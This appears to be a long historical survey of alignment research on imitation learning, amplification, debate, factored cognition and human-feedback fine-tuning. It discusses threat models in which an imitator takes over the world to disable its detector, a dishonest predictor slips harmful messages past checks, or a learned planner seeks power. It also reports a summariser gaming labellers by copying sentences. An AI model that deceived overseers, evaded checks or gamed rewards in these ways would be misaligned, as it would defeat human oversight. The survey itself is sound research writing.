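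Cohen thought the scheme might combine the disadvantages of imitation and maximisation, and that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world to switch Eva off. He later qualified the second objection, noting that in existing adversarial networks, the network that makes the fakes only has its weights adjusted after each guess and doesn't represent the detector as something in the world that it could interfere with.

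Christiano concluded that the main problem with imitation is its difficulty, because learning to imitate someone is often harder than reaching the same goal by other means. He noted that researchers were already working on this problem, and he didn't expect it to get radically worse as AI improved.

### More than the skill of the person copied

Taylor and colleagues (2016), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered a system that imitates an engineer designing a new type of jet engine. The system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. They also considered training an imitator to produce answers that a detector can't tell from a person's. If the detector can judge grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are right.

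Yudkowsky took this further in his March 2018 objections, which appeared in May with Christiano's replies. Exact imitation excited him because it would avoid a problem he expected any ordinary training method to have. If developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, they can easily check that the program does so, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would write only what the programmer would have written, so developers would not need to look for hidden behavior.

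But he thought imitating a person exactly was harder than outperforming one. Imitating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating him. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because an imitator needs all the abilities of whatever it imitates in addition to its own. By the same reasoning, an AI that could pass for human under the most thorough examination would probably be more intelligent than anyone on Earth.

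If a faithful imitator has to be that powerful, other people will be able to build dangerous AI before anyone can build the imitator. The developers' alignment plan would also depend on a very powerful system that nobody had yet aligned.

A less faithful imitation would require a less powerful AI, but its safety would depend on what kind of errors it made. Yudkowsky would have trusted a system that behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, but not one that merely seemed human to other people, because it might do anything they couldn't detect. Errors could also build up, since amplification trains new agents to imitate teams that already contain imitations.

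A participant in the 2019 discussion with Cohen made a similar argument about timing that didn't require perfection. Only a few of the possible minds with human-level ability are accurate copies of people, so a search should find something else first. Training a copy also takes data about human behaviour, which the participant called "specific and expensive". Reinforcement learning had also produced programs that matched people at multiplayer video games before imitations of people could.

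Cohen granted that some tasks, such as chess, are easier than modelling a person, but denied that taking over the world is one of them. Cohen argued that an AI would have to predict how people would respond to its plans and what would make them suspicious, so it would need a good model of the cleverest part of human thinking anyway. The participant answered that a dangerous AI could manage with a very rough model of people's *values*, since it would only need to know that they would oppose it, whereas a safe imitation would have to get those values right. Cohen thought that moderate mistakes about values would do little harm, and that complete indifference to human life would be a very large mistake for an imitator to make. They never settled which kind of system would come first, and both sides relied on little more than analogies.

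### Catching a dishonest predictor

Yudkowsky also asked how anyone would know that a powerful imitator was trying to imitate. He recalled that Christiano had earlier suggested training a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one would aim only to predict faithfully. The next step was to look for cases where the predictors disagreed and use a real person's behaviour to find out which were wrong.

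Yudkowsky estimated how long this would take. Imagine a team of imitated people who exchange a quadrillion messages, and suppose that a dishonest predictor could do its damage through any of a billion of them. It then needs to give only a millionth of its total probability to harmful messages, and on everything else it can predict as well as an honest rival. Each comparison with a real person lowers its odds against that rival by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁶. After a million comparisons the odds have fallen only to

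(1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

of what they were. It takes about seven million to reach odds of a thousand to one. With a million predictors in the contest, some dishonest ones could gamble on unlikely outcomes and gain a thousandfold advantage by luck, so Yudkowsky doubled the figure to 14 million. He thought, without being certain, that every bad predictor might require that many.

Each comparison uses a day of a person's thinking, which Yudkowsky had understood to be the plan's limit. A million people would have to work for two weeks to supply 14 million samples.

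Christiano guessed that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of samples for each bad predictor would be enough. He said that finding the method was a tricky mathematical problem but not a frightening one compared with the rest of alignment, and that even needing a million people wouldn't rule the plan out. By then, however, he had become pessimistic about this approach because he doubted that anyone could train such a large collection of predictors, and he wasn't confident that a million would be enough.

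### What Christiano relied on instead

Christiano agreed with much of this. He accepted that perfect imitation would avoid the Rubik's Cube problem, but he thought perfect imitation was implausible and said his plan didn't depend on it. He expected his imitations to "mess up all over the place", but aimed to keep them from becoming hostile.

This requirement is weaker than fidelity, and *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives a reason to think it can be met. Even a very crude model of people is enough to predict that they wouldn't want an AI to kill or manipulate them. An agent that gets many details of its user's values wrong can still learn to ask what the user wants, so its mistakes can be corrected along the way.

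Two other techniques were supposed to make up for the lack of exact imitation. In the first, "informed oversight", a stronger agent would audit a weaker one. The stronger agent would see something of how the weaker one reached its decisions, perhaps because the weaker agent shared weights with a network that explained them. The second, reliability, meant finding the situations in which an agent was likely to do something terrible before it met them in use, or proving that there were none. Christiano considered both problems hard, and said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone persuaded him that either was impossible.

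Informed oversight requires more than an overseer who is cleverer than the agent. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to write novels and plagiarizes. Copying a published book and changing the wording by some simple method takes little intelligence, so an AI much less intelligent than its overseer may get away with it. The overseer would spot the copying if the two books were side by side, but may never find the original. Christiano therefore wanted the overseer to see how the agent had produced its work.

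The exchange therefore changed what the plan depended on, though it didn't show that amplification was impossible. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against a plan that relies on faithful imitation for its safety. Christiano avoided the argument by giving up the guarantee that made imitation attractive and relying instead on two techniques that nobody yet had. He replied that other approaches to alignment would run into the same difficulties.

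### Starting the loop and testing it

Whether amplification needs a human-level imitator to *begin* is a separate question from whether anyone can *test* it on realistic problems without one.

One critic thought the first assistant would require something close to uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. The critic saw no need for further rounds of amplification in that case, since a trusted team of uploads could deal with the dangers of AI without them. Christiano replied that the first assistant doesn't have to be near human level, and that the first step requires only reinforcement learning, perhaps combined with imitation, which people could already do. Cotra's description of an agent that behaves as H would have behaved had misled the critic. Christiano agreed that this description was sloppy, since H is only a rough upper limit on the agent's intelligence.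 The agent also doesn't need a copy of H's values. It can represent most of them indirectly, as "what the operator wants".

The October 2018 experiments support him on this point, since X learned from scratch. But the questions in those experiments were about things like permutations and graphs, and H could answer the easiest ones alone.

Testing the central claim, that people can divide hard questions into easier ones, is more demanding. If H asks which neighbourhoods a new bus network would serve badly, X has to understand the question and know enough to give a useful answer. If X were a beginner, its answer would be useless and H would in effect be working alone, so a poor result wouldn't show whether the division was at fault or X was too weak. If H' replaces H, it also has to ask sensible questions about buses. Christiano could consistently deny that his plan needed a human-level imitator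 at the start and still have no way to test it on such questions with the models of 2018. Both X and H' would have to be competent over a broad range of human subjects, though neither would have to be a perfect copy of anyone.

### Would a good imitator be safe?

So far both sides had assumed that a sufficiently good imitation of a trustworthy person would be safe. David Krueger questioned this in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible network biased toward simple explanations should learn to predict those decisions by planning too, but perhaps not in exactly the same way. If a person looks only a few weeks ahead, the network might learn a planner with no time limit, because that is simpler to describe. Such a planner might pursue power as a means to its ends, even though the person never would.

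Krueger was tentative, allowing that small errors might be harmless and that developers could choose networks that are unable to plan. Cohen replied that human-like planning for roughly human-like goals is nothing like taking over the world. Krueger said he was worried about *superhuman* planning, because it would be the simpler hypothesis by most measures of simplicity.

Cohen answered that the data would rule out the hypothesis that the person is a superhuman planner with some goal. For most goals, such a planner would try to take over the world or do something similarly drastic. The person does not, so an ideal predictor would drop the hypothesis almost immediately. The hypothesis that the person plans with ordinary human ability towards a slightly wrong goal could survive much longer, but it would be far less dangerous.

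Krueger called this a very good argument but pointed out that neural networks aren't ideal predictors. He pictured them learning through a series of sudden insights, with memorised exceptions in between. A network might first discover planning in general and only later learn the limits and bad habits of human planning, and the period between the two would be dangerous.

Cohen returned to the subject with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with that control would let humanity die out. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person. Since training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, they argue that anyone who predicts such an outcome should justify every step leading to it.

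They reply to Krueger that the network has to explain all of its data, and that "people act like people, except in these few situations, where they plan perfectly" is a strangely complicated explanation. A dataset of only perfect plans would remove that complication, but people couldn't assemble one because they can't recognise perfect plans. Even very careful human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to make sure the paper is good. If the network does learn a planner that is slightly wrong, and a small change to its weights would make it predict people better, training will probably make that change.

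This account of where training should end up is convincing, but it doesn't fully answer Krueger's worry about what a network might do along the way. Cohen and Hutter also defend only systems that learn purely by imitating humans, and they remain worried about other kinds of AI. Christiano's plan used reinforcement learning as well. Even in imitative amplification, X learns from a team, and the historical record of what individual humans have done is little evidence about such teams.

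Cole Wyeth's 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* takes a middle position. Wyeth thinks a safe way to imitate a person should exist, but doubts that large neural networks are safe imitators by default. One of his reasons is Yudkowsky's later argument that an alien actress must be smarter than a person to predict what that person will do. A program can behave like a particular writer by producing one plausible next sentence, but to score well at prediction it has to estimate how likely the writer was to choose each possible sentence, which can take far more computation. Training might therefore produce a powerful reasoner inside the network instead of a simple simulation of the writer.

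Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks the difficulty can be avoided. If someone's next action is fully determined by what the imitator knows, predicting it is no harder than simulating it. He proposes giving the imitator recordings of the person's brain activity, which would make the next action much easier to predict. The recordings would then be made gradually more out of date, so that the imitator can't simply read a decision the person has already made. He wants this training to start from scratch, so that the imitator is unlikely to begin with much more intelligence than the person.

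### Copying a player and copying a learner

The discussion of Wyeth's post also covered another limit on imitation. A person can spend ten years becoming an expert in a field that didn't exist before, and the question was whether a system that copies the person's behaviour also acquires this ability to learn.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, proposed a test of whether a network could learn to continue another system's improvement by imitation. Researchers would train AlphaZero at chess until it reached an Elo rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and save copies of it at every stage. They would then train an ordinary network on the series of copies, which shows how each player turns into a slightly better one. After that, they would freeze the network's weights and have it continue the series. To pass, it would have to produce a player rated 3,500, which would score more than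 99 per cent against the best saved copy. Byrnes felt sure that it couldn't. A network can easily learn to play like one of the saved copies, but the improvement came from millions of games and repeated changes to AlphaZero's weights.

Wyeth agreed that existing methods would fail but expected future ones to succeed if the imitator could use a chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested how a language model might do something similar in Go. It could write out a position, the fourteen most promising moves and the fourteen best replies to each, about 200 boards, then revise its evaluation of the first position and train on the revised evaluation.

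Byrnes had no particular objection to this scheme, but it changes the model's weights by a method other than copying people, so the argument that imitators are safe no longer covers the whole system. He gave the example of a Pac-Man program that first learns from players who are kind to the ghosts. If it then learns by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth replied that he wanted the continued learning to be imitation too, with better algorithms that follow how a person changes over long periods.

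Byrnes developed the argument in March 2026 in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He concedes that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, able to consider every possible program, would eventually find the learning algorithm behind the behaviour and run it. But a real imitator is a particular kind of network. Once its weights are frozen, it can only use temporary internal states to reproduce what another system does by changing its weights millions of times. It might imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Byrnes doesn't think it could imitate the month of study itself in a way that would carry over to years spent building a new field.

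Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on data with everything connected with linear algebra removed, then given a textbook on the subject. He predicts that the model couldn't get beyond what the book says, because each idea depends on earlier ones that the model has never absorbed into its weights. One commenter objected that the model could write explanations for itself, each making the next idea easier to grasp. Byrnes answered that these notes would only make the textbook longer. He also said that nobody had run the experiment.

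Some evidence points the other way. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues described "algorithm distillation", which trains a network on records of other agents' learning so that it can improve at new tasks without changes to its weights. Byrnes was reluctant to take their results at face value, and a commenter who had tried to find out how such a network worked noted that the tasks were very simple.

If Byrnes is right, a frozen copy of H can't replace someone who thinks about a question for 22 years, as in Shah's illustration of amplification. The 2018 design doesn't quite depend on such a replacement, because X's weights change throughout training and X can learn what the team has worked out so far. But H, or H' in H's place, must still turn those 22 years of learning into short tasks that a copy of X can already do.

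## Human stand-ins and small projects while language models were weak

In 2018, no machine could discuss a bus network well enough to play X, H' or a debater. To get evidence anyway, researchers had people play the machines' roles in some experiments, and in others used machines on tasks that needed little language. In July 2019, Evans and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet published research on amplification for tasks in natural language.

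### The cat-or-dog game

The debate paper describes a small game played entirely by people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. One debater argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. Irving and colleagues advise assigning the sides at random, because people might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit. The debaters can write whatever they like and draw rectangles on the photograph, though the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel during the whole debate, and those pixels are the only information the judge can trust.

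The threat of revealing a pixel can establish its colour without anyone revealing it. If Alice falsely says that a point is green, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that it is green. In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob answers that the animal is a dog playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice draws a thin rectangle around the spot and replies that a blade of grass would show green at the top or bottom of it. Bob then needs another lie that fits everything said so far. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible reply, and then Alice reveals that pixel.

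The researchers played the game informally, and the honest player usually won. They found it extremely difficult to lie against someone who knew how to play, but they published no win rates and left formal tests to future work.

Nine months later, Irving was more doubtful. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), he and Askell point out that a judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player only has to describe what is there, while the liar has to invent a consistent animal quickly. People are bad at that, but a trained AI might not be, so the honest players may have won because their opponents were human. The digit game didn't have this weakness, because a search program chose the liar's moves.

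### The case for all-human debates

Irving and Askell still wanted many more experiments without machines. They suspected that debate works only if the judge is above some threshold of ability. Judges above it could follow honest arguments they would never have thought of, and would give up a bias once a debater exposed it. With judges below it, debaters would win by playing to the judges' biases, and stronger debaters would make the answers worse. Nobody knew which side of the threshold most people were on, but Irving and Askell thought researchers could start finding out immediately, without waiting for machines that could argue. They also expected some of the findings to remain useful even if debate was replaced, because the algorithms might change but people would not.

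A debate experiment should establish whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. If the debaters are beginners, honesty may win only because nobody has learned to lie well. So experimenters have to let debaters practise and keep the ones who win most, and even then a better liar might exist. Choosing a task is also hard. The experimenters must know the right answer, but a wrong one must sound plausible to the judge. The judge must know less than the debaters but still be able to check something. If a debater can write out a complete proof within the word limit, the experiment doesn't test debate.

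A few people at OpenAI tried debates about theoretical computer science with laypeople as judges. In one, on whether the problem classes P and BPP are probably equal, the judge believed the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out.

In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, a standard logic problem, and the liar described a fast method that doesn't work. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The honest debater used theirs to establish that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. In quantum mechanics, these probabilities are the squares of numbers called amplitudes. The liar's method subtracted an amount from one amplitude and added it to another, which can change the sum of the squares. If amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 both become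 0.7, for example, their squares add up to 0.98 instead of 1. The judge picked the honest debater, and so did several people who read only the transcript.

Irving and Askell say that these transcripts aren't data. The transcripts do illustrate what people can find out without a machine, such as how much it matters whether the judge may speak. Irving and Askell trust comparisons between formats more than absolute success rates, because a finding that one format beats another seems more likely to hold for AI debaters. They also think a failure might be easier to believe than a success, since judges who can't cope with human liars are unlikely to cope with better ones, while success against human liars is much weaker evidence of how judges would do against better ones.

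None of this tests the training, because the human debaters already spoke English and knew quantum physics, whereas the debaters in the 2018 design were supposed to start from random weights. No one checked whether a reward model could learn to predict the verdicts, either. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very capable AI might take millions or tens of millions of short human judgments. They hoped to replace as many of these as possible with knowledge the AI learned from books and the internet.

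### Ought's divided questions

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, used people to test the assumption behind amplification. In a July 2018 update, it described its "factored cognition" project as an attempt to answer difficult questions by dividing the work among people who "don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018).

In December, Ought (2018) reported on seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Most of the questions were reading comprehension problems from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each participant saw one small piece of the work at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or pass subquestions on. Problems that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, which was longer than a session, so the participants finished only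 a few. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve such problems reliably with more time and practice, but suspected that the sessions hadn't reached the hard part of factored cognition. It also concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic and that limiting how many characters they could read and write would be better.

In a second experiment, Relay, people took turns on programming puzzles, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. Dividing up the work may not be the only reason so few were solved, since some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, and only 25 of the puzzles received at least five attempts. Strangers also left bugs in one another's code. Some parts of the puzzles could be done separately, though. *Solving math problems by relay*, a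 later discussion of the experiment, gives the example of a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the whole puzzle.

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people divide up tasks to having them divide up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that any interesting task required an extremely large tree of subquestions and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A demonstration is also an incomplete training signal for an agent that can't copy it exactly, because it doesn't show which of two imperfect attempts is better. Christiano's block-stacking robot had the same problem. If people compare answers, their judgments can serve as a reward.

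In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far less than the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, and one of them was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, which both experts answered. For each question, another judge with the same limit had to decide which answer was honest, asking further questions if necessary. Quotations from the review, which the experts couldn't lie about, served the same purpose as the revealed pixel in the cat-or-dog game.

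By October 2019, Ought hadn't shown that this worked reliably. It had expected participants to develop good ways of questioning as they tried to win, but many of their tricks suited only these rules and these reviews. After more than two months, one tree of questions had grown to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, but nobody had answered the original question. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agree to explore a single branch, much as a debate follows a single line of argument.

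Ought (2020) then ran a simpler experiment, in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then assessed one step without seeing the others, and the method accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound.

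There were 24 true claims and 25 false ones. With the best settings for combining the judgments, which Ought chose after seeing the results, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. It was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. Two other settings gave 59 and 55 per cent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

The individual mistakes are more informative. One involved a false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. This was clear from remarks scattered through the review, but no short quotation could convey it. In another case, the subclaims left out something essential, but the opposing expert could not point this out because they could only quote the review. Ought proposed letting these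 experts explain their objections, which would fix the second problem. The first is more serious for factored cognition, since the meaning of a passage may depend on the whole text, which no judge sees. Ought hoped that larger trees would help.

These experiments tested the division of work with helpers who could already read. They couldn't show whether X would learn anything from the team's answers, or how many examples H' would need before it could ask the questions a person would. Ought began to study the second problem using GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 successor to GPT. It trained the model on examples of breaking up questions such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system then looked up the subquestions on Google and answered about 30 per cent of the original questions correctly.

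Another set asked for estimates, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, which one can estimate by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's steps matched people's only 15 per cent of the time, even with the examples in a rigid format. Ought also tried to predict how much data such training would need. In its small tests, each halving of the model's error on new examples, as measured by its training objective, multiplied the data needed by the same factor. If that factor were ten, halving the error twice would take a hundred times as much data. Ought called the results weak evidence that adapting general language models to this job might be promising.

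### Three projects for machines

Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked with Ought, proposed using machines instead of human stand-ins, on tasks the machines could handle. They outlined three projects but left many of the choices open. As of June 2019 they were not working on any of the projects, and they invited others to collaborate.

One project was to apply amplification to school mathematics, using problems from an existing collection that covers algebra, calculus, probability and number theory. One example is "Let j = -5 - 28. Is j/6*(-14) a composite number?" A model might first find that j is −33, then that the expression equals 77, and finally that 77 is 7 × 11 and therefore composite. A program generates the problems, so there are plenty, and the researchers thought that running it in reverse might help produce the steps. People could supply other steps later. Distillation would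 then train the model to give the final answer in a single step.

The baseline was a Transformer with 30 million weights, trained directly on correct answers. It solved 76 per cent of new problems like those in its training, and 50 per cent of problems beyond that range, such as ones with larger numbers. Evans and colleagues thought amplification would help most with the problems beyond that range, because a large problem can be broken down into familiar small ones. They also suggested a comparison with a network that learns to write out the same steps along with the answer, but never uses them to solve subproblems. This would show whether any improvement came from amplification or just from the additional data.

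Another project would use execution traces as training data. A trace records what a program does as it runs, including which procedures call which others. In a trace of 48 + 37, a program might add 8 and 7, write 5, carry 1, then add 4, 3 and 1. Other researchers had already trained networks to reproduce such steps. One network learned to add numbers, sort them and rotate three-dimensional models. A later design that could call its own procedures generalised perfectly on a few simple tasks.

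Evans and colleagues wanted to go further and distil a long computation into a single call to the network. They expected this to be difficult, because errors would be larger on unfamiliar inputs and would disrupt later rounds of training. The baselines were also hard to beat, since simple statistical methods might predict a program's next step better than a neural network, and the original program would do the whole task without error. The project would therefore be a way to study amplification, with programs supplying the decompositions as they had in the five algorithmic tasks.

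The remaining project addressed distillation errors. After amplification, a model can answer a question quickly with one call or more slowly and reliably with many. Using the slow method every time would be wasteful, so Evans and colleagues proposed training a system to choose between the two. They proposed using the mathematics and programming problems because their difficulty is easy to vary. The fast method would come from distillation, as before. The system could learn when to use the slow method by running both during training, or it could use the slow method whenever the fast one's confidence was low. The second option works only if the confidence matches how often the fast method is right. The baselines were systems that use the same amount of computation on every question, simple rules that use more on harder questions, and networks that adjust their own computation without amplification.

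### Reward models in place of imitation

A month after the amplification paper, Leike, Krueger and colleagues, a group based mainly at DeepMind, proposed a version that didn't depend on imitation (*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018). They doubted that imitation could compete in the long run, partly because an expert's actions reveal little of the thinking behind them. For example, if an insight came from an analogy with an unrelated problem, a record of the expert's actions wouldn't include the analogy. They preferred reinforcement learning with a reward model, as in the earlier backflip experiment.

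They proposed recursive reward modeling for results that are too hard for the user to judge alone. The user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to judge without help. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. In their example, the final agent writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. These assistants do a different job from the novelist, whereas in the October experiments X learned to answer the same questions as the team that trained it.

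Leike and colleagues consider this a form of iterated amplification. It depends on the assumption that judging a result is easier than producing it, which they admit can fail for yes-or-no questions unless the agent also has to explain its answer. The user still has to divide up the work of judging, because if no assistant looks at the novel's ending, the novelist has no reason to write a good one. One agent could list what to check and another could look for omissions. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one agent to the next, which had also worried Christiano.

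Recursive reward modeling depended less on imitation than amplification did. It didn't need H', the network that predicts which question a person would ask next. Because its assistants were trained with rewards, they could also work in ways that no person would.

But the assistants still have to do their tasks well. Leike and colleagues say that most educated people could do the work of the novelist's assistants, but that work is easy only by human standards. Even GPT made many mistakes on multiple-choice questions about short passages from school exams, and describing how a character changes over several hundred pages is much harder.

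It is also unclear how the user would train the first assistant from scratch. When a simulated robot moves at random, some of its movements look slightly more like a backflip than others, and a person can reward those. But a user would have no reason to prefer one random plot summary over another, just as a judge would have no reason to prefer one random debater over another. The proposal therefore needed capable language systems about as much as amplification did.

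Leike and colleagues called their research direction "shovel-ready", which was true of ordinary reward modeling. Researchers could hide a video game's score from the agent and use that score to generate feedback in place of a person. But such games don't require assistants that can read, so they were little help in testing the recursive part.

Leike and colleagues also considered using the large amount of prose and video that people had already produced. One option was to pay people to label it, which they estimated would cost about $50 million for all the films longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours. The other was to learn from the material without labels, and they mentioned "unsupervised pretraining" in parentheses as an example. Elsewhere they speculated that an agent that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation might need much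 less feedback than one learning them from scratch.

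## How pretrained language models replaced training from scratch

Rohin Shah had mentioned "GPT-2 style language models" as a completely different way people might build AI, and found it very hard to predict how amplification would compare. The two approaches turned out to be compatible. Researchers including Christiano, Irving and Amodei used human judgments, divided tasks and self-play to train existing language models further.

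### Human preferences on top of GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method of the backflip experiment to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. They gave it four tasks: continuing a passage of fiction cheerfully, continuing one with vivid description, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles. The training had three steps:

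1. GPT-2 writes four outputs for the same text, and a person picks the best.
2. A copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer learns to predict these choices. This is the reward model.
3. Another copy writes two million outputs, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

A random network couldn't have got past the first step. The continuations were 24 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A network that picked tokens at random would produce any particular continuation about once in 10¹¹³ attempts, and a person comparing four of its outputs would have no reason to prefer any of them.

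Reinforcement learning can also destroy the English that pretraining supplied, since the reward model is reliable only for text like the text it learned from. In a run without safeguards, the model produced phrases like "easily easily easily!" To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R = r − β ln(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for an output, π and ρ are the probabilities that the new and the original model give to that output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the logarithm equals the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. Christiano's block-stacking robot had no goal except to minimise this measure, whereas here it merely limits how far the model can drift for the sake of a higher reward. The ideal model gives each output a probability proportional to

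ρ × e^(r/β).

With β = 0.1, the value used for news articles, one extra point of reward makes an output about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others. But an output with zero probability under the original model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so the method selects from what the pretrained model can already write.

For the two fiction tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations labellers preferred to those of the original model 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. Training with 20,000 comparisons did no better. The 5,000 comparisons amounted to one human judgment for every 400 outputs in training, or 0.25 per cent. Christiano's favourable estimate of the cost of oversight had assumed 0.01 per cent.

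The summaries took up to 60,000 comparisons, and the results were odd:

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers preferred the model's summary to one by a person | 96% | 84% |
| Labellers preferred it to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Sentences copied whole from the text | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |
| Accurate summaries before this training, out of 30 | 6 | 6 |

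The model had learned to skip greetings and other preamble and then copy whole sentences. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true and very quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers had relied on this quick check, which would explain why they preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. If so, the reward model learned this habit as well as the labellers' standards. Amplification and debate also depend on such judgments, and the researchers thought language models were unlikely to be ready for either method in full generality.

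### Summarising books in pieces

A labeller can check a summary of a Reddit post in a minute but would need days for a novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, dealt with this by dividing the work. They trained GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in versions with 6 billion and 175 billion weights. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, and the books averaged more than 100,000 words, so the model worked upwards from short passages:

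1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarises each one, with its summaries of earlier passages as background.
2. The program joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. This leaves about 20 summaries.
3. The program and the model repeat this, usually twice more, until there is one summary of the whole book.

Labellers judged each summary only against the text it was written from, so nobody had to read the whole book during training. Each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much if labellers had read the whole book first.

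Wu and colleagues call their method a form of iterated amplification, and it is probably the closest descendant of the October 2018 experiments. A model trained on small parts of a task helps a person supervise larger parts. But the method has no H', because a program always divides the book in the same way. The model also learned mainly from rewards. It first imitated summaries written by labellers, and then a reward model was trained on their choices between pairs of summaries. In a test on single passages with the smaller model, 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better results than 20,000 written summaries, and a comparison took a third as long as writing a summary. This supports the decision by Ought and Leike's group to move from demonstrations to judgments, although the two approaches were about equal with half as much data.

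The researchers also left out distillation. They didn't train a network to go straight from a book to its summary, so each new book takes about 220 calls to the model. Distillation would have required a network that could read a whole novel at once. It also wouldn't have saved much computation, because reading the 200 passages takes most of it. In the permutation puzzles, by contrast, distillation replaced dozens of look-ups with a single call.

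To test the system, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which were in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote summaries and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best large model's summaries scored 6, and about 15 per cent scored 5. Their average score was well below that of the human summaries, and many read like lists of events.

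Some errors came from dividing the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Ought's judges had made the same kind of mistake about the film critic's "kids" and "brats". Better training on each passage can't correct this, because the missing information isn't in the passage.

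Other errors built up on the way to the top of the tree, as Christiano had feared for his chain of agents. Summaries of whole books received lower ratings than summaries at any single level. Further training at the higher levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on all levels. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. On the positive side, training on a small part of the tree carried over to the rest, so a network that had learned to summarise a dozen passages could summarise a book.

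### Language models that learn to debate

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained models to debate, but this did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were more successful in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were copies of an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, that could already follow instructions. Before self-play, they trained the model to imitate transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4.

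The debates were about short stories that the judge couldn't see, except for passages the debaters quoted. One debater had to defend the right answer to a question and the other a tempting wrong one, whereas in the 2018 game the agents choose their answers. The judge was a version of GPT-4 trained further on human verdicts in earlier debates, similar to the reward model that Irving and colleagues had planned. The judge didn't change while the debaters learned.

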